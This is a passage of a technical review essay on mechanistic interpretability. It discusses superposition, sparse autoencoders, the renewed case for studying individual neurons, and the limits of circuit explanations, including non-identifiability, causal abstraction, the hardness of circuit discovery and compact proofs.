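| Repeating an earlier name | Two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers | The main steps of the copying | What else the same heads do |
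| Choosing the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 87% of the gap between two logits, for one type of sentence | The feed-forward layers and other types of sentence |
| Naming a capital in two steps | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The main path on a few prompts | The size of the shortcut, and why heads attend where they do |
| Naming a capital in two steps | Gemma-2-2B | The middle step, in 97 of 100 questions | Most of the rest of the computation |
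| Planning a rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned words in about half of the poems; inserted words worked 70% of the time | Poems with no visible plan, and most of how the line is written |
| Breaking a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | All the main steps; the final rule has an AUC of 0.91 | Combining several line widths, changing widths, and choosing the next word |
| Closing quoted text | Weight-sparse transformer | Nearly all of it, with 12 nodes and nine connections | Whether ordinary models use the same circuit |
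| Closing nested lists | Weight-sparse transformer | The main steps, well enough to predict mistakes | 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that also contribute |
| Solving true-or-false logic problems | Four models with 7 to 14 billion weights | The order of the stages and the main movements of information, on 35% to 77% of pairs with the facts first | How the models evaluate "and" and "or", and why they fail |

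## What are the right parts to take a model apart into?

Researchers have so far divided models into different kinds of parts. The circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku consist mainly of features from a second network, and OpenAI's circuit for closing quoted text relies on single neurons in a model with very few connections. The choice of parts affects how hard a mechanism is to explain, because a computation that involves a dozen parts of one kind may involve thousands of another.

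Neurons seem like the natural choice because they are already in the model, so nobody has to train anything to find them, and each one affects later layers through a single number. Most interpretability researchers gave up on them in the early 2020s, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

### Neurons with several meanings

The most famous problem case was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

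In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic had raters score neurons in a one-layer language model from 0 to 14 by how well they could explain them. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI automated the writing of explanations and found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

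The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If this is right, neurons should look like arbitrary mixtures of features.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a tiny model has two neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative, and has to represent three features: eggs, cars and legal text. It can give them three directions that are 120° apart:

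eggs: d₁ = (1, 0)

cars: d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

legal text: d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about eggs produces the activations h = (1, 0). A later layer can detect which features are present by taking the dot product of h with each direction, which gives 1 for eggs and −0.5 for each of the others. If the layer then sets negative numbers to zero, the result is 1, 0 and 0, which correctly identifies eggs as the only feature present. The same method works for a text about cars or a legal text.

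Errors arise when two features occur together. A text about an egg thrown at a car gives h = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer gets 0.5 for eggs, 0.5 for cars and 0 for legal text, so both features appear at half their true strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and the later layer gets 0 for each. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. The model can therefore represent a third feature with only rare errors. The tradeoff is much better in a space with thousands of dimensions, which has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular and so barely interfere.

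Each neuron in the example is hard to interpret because it responds to a mixture of topics. One neuron's output is 1 for eggs and −0.5 for both cars and legal text, while the other's is positive for cars and negative for legal text. The mixture is also arbitrary, since turning all three directions by the same angle would work equally well and give each neuron a different mixture. If real models work like this, the things that one neuron responds to need not have anything in common.

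A model can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, a model with two neurons could represent only two features, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own axis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover directions like d₁, d₂ and d₃ when researchers have only the activations. For an activation x, the standard version computes

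f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f contains the strength of each feature and is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1, so x̂ is a sum of directions weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b_enc and b_dec to minimise

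Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In the example above, the autoencoder could describe the egg activation (1, 0) exactly as either 1 × d₁ or 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The first description has a penalty of λ and the second has a penalty of 4λ, so training favours the first, which uses only the egg feature. Many later versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

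Early results were impressive. Anthropic's raters gave the median feature 12 out of 14 on the same one-layer model where the median neuron scored 0. Some features responded to DNA sequences, legal text or Hebrew. In 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers strengthened it, the model described itself as the bridge.

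### Where the features fall short

A sparse autoencoder's copy of an activation is never exact, and small errors can make the language model's predictions much worse. In a 2024 post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated the damage from replacing one layer's activations with copies from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

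A simplified formula shows how a small error can cost so much. With rounded constants from a widely used 2022 fit, a language model's loss falls with its training compute C roughly as

L = 1.7 + a / C^0.15

Here a is a constant, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. If a model has a loss of 2.0, only 0.3 of that depends on training. A tenfold cut in compute raises this part to about 0.42, which increases the total loss by only 6%, to 2.12.

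Papers often obscured this by comparing the autoencoder with a much worse alternative, such as deleting the activations. If a model's loss is 2.0 and deleting the activations would raise it to 10, an autoencoder that raises it to 2.12 "recovers" 98.5% of the difference. Leo Gao, later the first author of OpenAI's weight-sparse study, agreed in reply that such numbers were misleadingly large. Gao also wanted to judge autoencoders by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

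Another weakness is that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations and changed only those numbers. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty gave more consistent features than those that keep only the strongest features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. That seems right, because two searches for the model's own parts should find mostly the same parts.

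In March 2025, Nanda and others at Google DeepMind reported that they had tested whether the features were useful in practice by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the ordinary activations detected it almost perfectly, even in types of prompt it hadn't been trained on. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

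The penalty in the loss may contribute to problems like these. Suppose a model represents "egg" as the sum of five attributes, such as fragile, round and small, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A description that uses a separate feature for each attribute has a penalty of 5λ. A single "egg" feature that points in the combined direction has a strength of √5, so its penalty is only about 2.2λ. An autoencoder with enough features will therefore tend to learn "egg" and leave out "fragile", even if the model uses fragility to decide where the egg goes in a stack.

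Two features can also look alike but have different effects. A May 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes features that are active on the same prompt but connect to entirely different later features, so only one of them affects the output. Researchers could tell such features apart more easily after looking at those connections.

A less drastic alternative is to build features directly from groups of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) does this by approximating a table of neuron activations A as a product of two smaller tables:

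A ≈ ZY, with no negative numbers in Y

Each column of Z is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and Y gives the strength of each group on each token. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups worked better than sparse autoencoder features for steering the model's output. Related features shared some neuron combinations, which suggests that the combinations are not arbitrary.

### The case for going back to neurons

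Cammarata helped make the original case for superposition but now argues that the evidence for it was misread. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts, for instance, seems to respond to a V shape that both share. In another famous example, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought these neurons stored the feature temporarily for later neurons to decode, but Cammarata re-examined the example and found no later neuron that reads that combination.

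The last layer of InceptionV1 was indeed hard to interpret, but Cammarata attributes this to its architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, smaller networks would combine more unrelated things because they have less room. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This comparison is better evidence than the reinterpretation of old examples, because the two explanations predict different results.

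A 2022 experiment by Anthropic also suggests that a language model's design affects how easily people can interpret its neurons. When Anthropic changed the rule that each neuron applies to its input, the share of neurons that people could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%. But the change may have made other features harder to find.

Neurons in many current language models work a little differently from the classic ones. If h is the residual stream as the feed-forward layer receives it, a neuron's activation is

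activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

The neuron then adds activation × w to the residual stream. The lists g, u and w are fixed after training. SiLU is close to zero for large negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged, so the first factor works like a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add or subtract a multiple of w. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and treats them separately.

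In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Larger models gave similar results. Many apparent exceptions seem to arise because a neuron's job expanded during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

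The 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter rater might call that three jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against taking the number too precisely. Raters may also be misled by hindsight, since a determined person can link almost any two things. "V shape" sounds convincing once someone has suggested it, but a better test is whether people can use a written description to predict how the neuron will respond to new text.

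### Testing written descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran that test in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. All of them, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, an AI interpretability startup. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides the neurons in its feed-forward layers into groups called experts and uses a component called the router to select a few experts for each token.

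They began by removing the weakest activations among the chosen experts' neurons. Removing 92.2% of them raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the model's output on any one token seems to depend mostly on the strongest activations. By the rough formula above, cutting training compute by about two-thirds would also raise a loss of 2.0 by 2.9%. That is a meaningful drop in performance, though well below Bushnaq's figures for sparse autoencoders. The comparison is only approximate because the two methods change different parts of the model.

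AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model received only the description and had to predict the neuron's behaviour:

- It could tell passages in which the neuron was active from random passages with 95% accuracy.
- It could estimate the neuron's activation token by token, where the activation was high. When these estimates replaced the real values, they repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that it was possible to repair.
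- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these, because random text is an easy comparison. A vague description such as "American places" would distinguish text about Colorado from most random passages, but not from text about Utah. With only a vague description, it is much harder to write text that sets a new record. Tigges and colleagues also report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is weaker than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay. They say a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, and a short description can cover them.

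### Judging a neuron by what it adds

A neuron may look polysemantic only because people judge it by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead judged neurons by what they contribute to the output. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it is some evidence from outside Goodfire.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name "John". But the neuron's output is easy to describe, because in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

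In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. Researchers who compare neurons in different layers need to know that the same direction has the same meaning in both.

The 1% figure counts occasions on which a neuron adds two concepts together, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A neuron could still serve different purposes on different occasions. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates which words a direction will make more likely. It does this by averaging how small changes at one layer affect the model's final layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to this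 average, and that a version which mostly discards them gives better readings. The figure might change if the count were repeated with that version.

Neurons have also done reasonably well as practical tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without training anything. The neurons did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons share at least some of the disadvantage that DeepMind found in sparse autoencoder features, although they are much easier to obtain. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

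### How much of the model is this sparse?

The 92.2% result came from one model and covered only some of its neurons. The token also passes through a "shared expert", which is always active and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. With the shared expert included, the Goodfire test kept about 18% of the active neurons in its model, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together required keeping 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

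Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Percentages alone make large models look easier to explain than they are, because the difficulty of following a computation depends on how many neurons are active.

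*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image network from 2012. It compares the network's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The most important components gave a fuller account of the network than the most important neurons, and participants in a user study found the components easier to understand. Cammarata would presumably blame the old architecture again, which may be right but needs testing in AlexNet itself.

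Neurons may be readable even if the residual stream is not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, which carries the results of every earlier layer in a few thousand numbers. A feed-forward layer usually has several times as many neurons and handles only its own computation, so less compression is needed. Overlap would also do more harm there, because interference like that in the three-feature example would disturb the computation, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than the overlap saved.

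Linsefors also points to a method that divides a model's weights into components and finds fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. If that is right, these layers don't have to perform more functions than they have neurons. It would also explain how sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and direct studies of neurons can both find something real. But people who trace a mechanism through several layers have to follow it through the residual stream, so readable neurons wouldn't entirely remove the problem of superposition.

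### The critics

Cammarata's essay spread quickly, and some readers concluded that researchers had largely solved interpretability. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

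Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the good news was limited and not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

These comments date from October, before the November studies supplied measurements, so "hunch" is now too dismissive for the claim about neurons. Hilton's objection still stands, and it doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, because people could label most of the neurons and still understand very little of what they do together. Nobody has an agreed way to calculate the share of a model that people understand, so 0.01% is best read as "almost none of it".

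Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes outside checks more valuable. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% estimate.

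### The choice of test texts

The texts researchers use to study a neuron can make it look simpler than it is. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a second, rarer function connected with tornadoes. If the texts included no weather reports, the neuron would seem to have only the first function.

A router can have a similar effect without anyone choosing the texts. inneratom-ai found that an expert's neurons look unusually selective only when one counts just the tokens that reach that expert. For two models of this type, inneratom-ai also sorted the tokens by a standard clustering method instead of by router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

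testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that explanations matter most in unfamiliar situations, because that is where models may behave in unexpected ways. The post suggests trying several kinds of unusual text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words, and rare tokens that trigger strange behaviour
- the standing instructions that developers give a model
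- malicious prompts, including those designed to get around a model's safety training

It also proposes that an explanation should let us predict the model's behaviour better than we could from reading the prompt alone. "This neuron responds to Colorado" doesn't meet that standard when the prompt is about Colorado, because a reader would already expect the model to mention Denver. Identifying the Texas features in Haiku did better, because it explained what would happen if someone replaced them with California features.

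The stacking puzzle was deliberately unusual. A neuron that responds to eggs in recipes may also respond to the eggs in the puzzle, or the odd combination of objects may activate it in a way that its description doesn't cover. We can't tell which from the description's accuracy on ordinary text.

### From readable neurons to a whole behaviour

Even if every neuron had an accurate description, explaining GPT-4's answer about the eggs would still require working out which neurons mattered and how they combined. GPT-4's neurons are not public, but the largest Gemma 3 model has 286,000 neuron activations per token, or about 57 million for a 200-token answer. Most of these probably deal with grammar, formatting and other matters unrelated to stacking.

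Researchers can reduce such numbers by looking for the neurons that change the answer on a narrow task. inneratom-ai acknowledges that researchers at Transluce had already shown in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and accurate. About 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. But that task has two possible answers, and researchers can compare sentences that differ in one word. A stacking plan has many acceptable versions, and its steps depend on each other.

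Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent related concepts, which makes the result interpretable, but no single neuron holds the fact. If removing any one neuron has almost no effect, researchers have to test groups, and 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

The more descriptions an explanation relies on, the more likely it is also to contain an error. If it relies on 20 descriptions and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 are right. The descriptions also leave out attention, which controls what facts about the laptop are available where the model writes about the bottle.

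Accurate descriptions of a model's individual parts can still leave its overall computation unexplained. In the modular-addition network, most neurons closely follow one wave, so "follows the wave with k = 14" is a short and accurate description of a neuron. But a complete list of such descriptions would not show that the network adds two numbers, because that depends on how the waves combine. Similarly, labels for Haiku's character-count features would not explain how the model produces a line break.

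A researcher might find that neurons for "fragile", "flat" and "square arrangement" are active when GPT-4 works on the stacking puzzle. All three could be active whether GPT-4 relied on recall, rules or a model of the scene. To learn which it used, the researcher would have to know what the later layers do with the outputs of those neurons.

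## Can there be one correct explanation, and can it be checked?

Suppose a research team worked out how the later layers use those neurons and found a set of parts that reproduces a model's stacking plans. Another team might find a different set that works just as well and conclude that the model uses a different method. Something similar has already happened with a much simpler task. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published explanations of the same small model, one by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and one by Stander and colleagues (2024). Each seemed valid by itself, but Wu and colleagues (2024) observed that the two mechanisms are incompatible.

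A disagreement like that may mean somebody made a mistake. But several explanations can pass every test that researchers usually run, and then more careful work with the same tests won't resolve the disagreement. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

### Two methods in four neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR): given two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, it should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons, and ReLU again turns negative numbers into zero:

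n₁ = ReLU(a − b)

n₂ = ReLU(b − a)

n₃ = ReLU(a + b)

n₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2n₄

The network's answer is 1 if the output is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The output is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 in the other cases, so the answer is always right.

To look for a circuit, a researcher can set some of the neurons to zero and check whether the rest still give the right answer on all four inputs. There are 16 ways to choose which neurons to keep, and six of them work. Two of those six are minimal, which means that removing any further neuron breaks them:

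- **n₁ and n₂.** One is active only for "a but not b", and the other only for "b but not a".
- **n₃ and n₄.** One is active when at least one input is 1, and the other cancels it when both are.

These circuits share no neurons and use different methods, yet each is 100% accurate on its own. Even a single circuit can have several descriptions. One person might describe n₃ and n₄ as logic ("a or b, but not both") and another as arithmetic ("add the inputs, and subtract 2 if the sum is 2").

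Removing neurons one at a time from the full network doesn't show which explanation is correct. The network still gets everything right if any one of n₁, n₂ or n₃ is removed, but without n₄ it gives the wrong answer when both inputs are 1. So n₄ seems essential, even though n₁ and n₂ can do the task by themselves. The network needs n₄ only to cancel n₃.

Unusual inputs are more informative. If a is 0.4 and b is 0, the full network outputs 0.8, which counts as 1, but each minimal circuit outputs only 0.4, which counts as 0. So neither circuit fully explains the network, which runs both methods and adds their results.

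Trained networks have the same problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can fit the same network. Méloux's team used tiny networks so that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

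### Looking for an algorithm inside a network

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The usual standard for success is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's intermediate steps has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change to the network's activations.

Sutter and colleagues used a task with four items, which the model received as lists of numbers. The answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For "egg, egg, cup, nail", only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". Suppose a researcher replaces the result for the first pair with the one from "egg, cup, nail, nail", where the first pair doesn't match. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the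 algorithm's answer becomes "yes". If the network uses this algorithm, the corresponding swap in its activations should also produce a "yes".

To make that swap, the researcher has to know where the network stores the result. An alignment map, φ, rewrites the activations h as another list of the same length, in which certain entries stand for each step of the algorithm:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the entries for the first pair taken from φ(h_other))

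The network then finishes its run from h′. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The choice of φ reflects a theory about how networks store information. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, the researcher is assuming that each step has its own neurons. If φ is linear and rotates the activations, the researcher is assuming that each step has its own directions. A non-linear φ only has to be reversible, so it allows almost any arrangement.

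### When the map does the work

The last option sounds the most open-minded, but it makes the test meaningless. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The swapped-in values must come from runs on possible inputs, and the proof needs five assumptions:

- One can number the possible inputs, as with finite pieces of text.
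- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because φ can act as a lookup table. Each input produces different activations, so φ can map them to the values that the algorithm's steps would produce for that input. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can supply activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, even if the network carries out none of the algorithm's steps.

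These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring computer rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different activations. A network might be unable to produce some answers, but this seems rare in practice.

They also tried networks that could not do the task, a case the proof doesn't cover. With a non-linear map, a small network with random weights matched the algorithm for the four items on more than 80% of swaps. They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The algorithm for this task checks the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learn the task, but the non-linear map matched every size of model to the algorithm perfectly before any training. An untrained network can't be using the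 algorithm, so the map itself must have learned to do the task.

Two restrictions make the test more meaningful. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names it hadn't seen in training, the match was poor, so the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general mechanism. When they allowed only linear maps, the match followed the language model's real performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of the model's training.

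Linear maps are only a partial solution. They sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task. They can also miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition that linear maps are better here, and recommend deciding case by case.

Probes have the same problem, since a powerful probe can compute an answer that the model never does. One check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, much as Li and colleagues did with their Othello probes. If the map succeeds on the trained network, fails on the untrained one and works on new names, the trained network probably contains something like the algorithm. It could still be using a second method as well, as in the XOR network.

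### Why small circuits are hard to find

With four neurons, anyone can test all 16 combinations. The modular-addition network has 512 neurons, which give 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) combinations, too many for any computer to test.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, showed that there are limits to how much of that work a clever method could avoid. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks like the feed-forward layers of a transformer. They proved that one problem, finding a circuit of at most a given size that gives the same answer as the whole network on a single input, is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. The problem is still hard when the network is shallow, and finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest is also hard.

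A circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder to find. This partly explains why circuits that work on a test set often fail on other inputs, as both minimal XOR circuits did when a was 0.4. Counting the circuits that work is also hard, so nobody can determine how many rival explanations a large model has.

By contrast, it is easy to find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. This may partly explain why research on labelling neurons has advanced faster than research on how they work together.

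Adolfi and colleagues also identified a more modest goal that computers can reach quickly, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without, but it may include unnecessary ones. To find one, a researcher can remove neurons in any order until the behaviour breaks, then put the last one back. In the XOR network, removing n₂ preserves the behaviour, but then removing n₃ breaks it. Putting n₃ back leaves n₁, n₃ and n₄, although n₁ isn't needed. Removing n₁ and n₂ first would have led to the smaller circuit, n₃ and n₄.

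A widely used automatic method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues also tests parts one at a time, removing each one whose removal has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results are often useful but vary with the task and settings.

These hardness results are about the worst case, so they don't show that every network is difficult. Training may produce networks whose structure makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, though they write that the results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret models. For single inputs, they show that the search can be translated into a well-studied type of logic puzzle that existing programs often solve quickly.

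Researchers rarely need the smallest circuit. Induction heads and the line-breaking mechanism in Haiku were useful discoveries even though nobody proved they were minimal. The hardness results are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to guarantee that an explanation leaves nothing out.

### What makes one explanation better than another?

If several explanations fit, researchers need reasons for choosing between them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start with four requirements. An explanation must be about the model itself, not the larger program that chooses tokens or uses tools. It must also refer to things that exist in the model, give an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

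They also require faithfulness, which they define as the extent to which an explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. By this standard, an account of the XOR network that mentions only n₃ and n₄ predicts all four answers but is incomplete, because it omits half of what the network computes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that every model has one ideal explanation, given by the structure it has learned. They argue that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal representations didn't roughly correspond to things in the world. This is a good reason to expect some structure inside a successful network, but we can't tell from it which structure is there. For example, the "clock" and "pizza" networks both learned modular addition, but in different ways.

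In practice, they accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to steer a model may need only a rough account, while someone who wants to guarantee its behaviour needs a very precise one. So two different explanations can both be right if one is a less detailed version of the other. This doesn't apply to the two XOR circuits, because neither is a less detailed version of the other.

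To compare rival explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend several qualities, including simplicity and success on data that nobody had when the explanation was written. A good explanation should also be hard to vary, which they define by the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises its score.

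This helps with the problem of adding rules to rescue an explanation of the stacking puzzle. Suppose a rule-based explanation gives a probability of 0.9 to each of a model's answers on 20 stacking puzzles. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is about −3.0. Adding the rule "heavy things go low" might raise each probability to 0.95 and the first term to −1.5. If writing the rule takes 10 bits, the score still falls by about 8.5, so the extra rule isn't justified. It would be worth adding only if it gave the same improvement on each of about 130 puzzles or more.

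The result depends on how one measures complexity. Ranking explanations by the number of things they mention can give a different order from ranking them by the length of their descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this and list a clear definition of simplicity among the field's needs.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and are especially positive about a third, compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to guarantee that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy, with less computation than running the model on every possible input.

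*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The models had one layer, with attention but no feed-forward part. For a model that receives four numbers from 0 to 63, the simplest proof is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. If someone works out that an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, they can instead check from the weights how much more strongly the head attends to each number than to each smaller one. That takes at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, plus a check that the copying works.

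A shorter proof may guarantee less, because it must cover the worst that the unexplained parts could do. The researchers found that better understanding led to more efficient proofs, and that they could use the strength of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation was.

The XOR network shows why this is a stricter test than running a circuit in isolation. Its two minimal circuits, n₁ with n₂ and n₃ with n₄, each scored 100% in isolation, but understanding only one of them isn't enough to guarantee every answer. Someone who understands n₃ and n₄, but knows only that n₁ and n₂ each lie between 0 and 1, can guarantee the right answer for the two inputs where that answer is 1. They can't guarantee it for the other two, because n₁ and n₂ might push the output above 0.5. Someone who understands n₁ and n₂, but knows only the possible ranges of n₃ and n₄, can't guarantee any of the four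 answers. Someone who understands all four neurons can guarantee every answer.

Wu's team used a compact proof in this way to check a fuller account of the kind of model that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had explained in very different ways. Yip and colleagues' guarantee for modular addition uses a similar idea.

The main obstacle is small errors with no pattern. If a calculation contains 100 independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum will typically be about 0.1. But researchers can't assume in a proof that the errors partly cancel out, so the guarantee has to hold even if they add up to 1. Over many layers, this could make the guarantee useless, even if the explanation is good. The researchers also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the model from the proofs.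 Nobody has shown that the method would work for a large language model.

### Predicting a model better than sampling does

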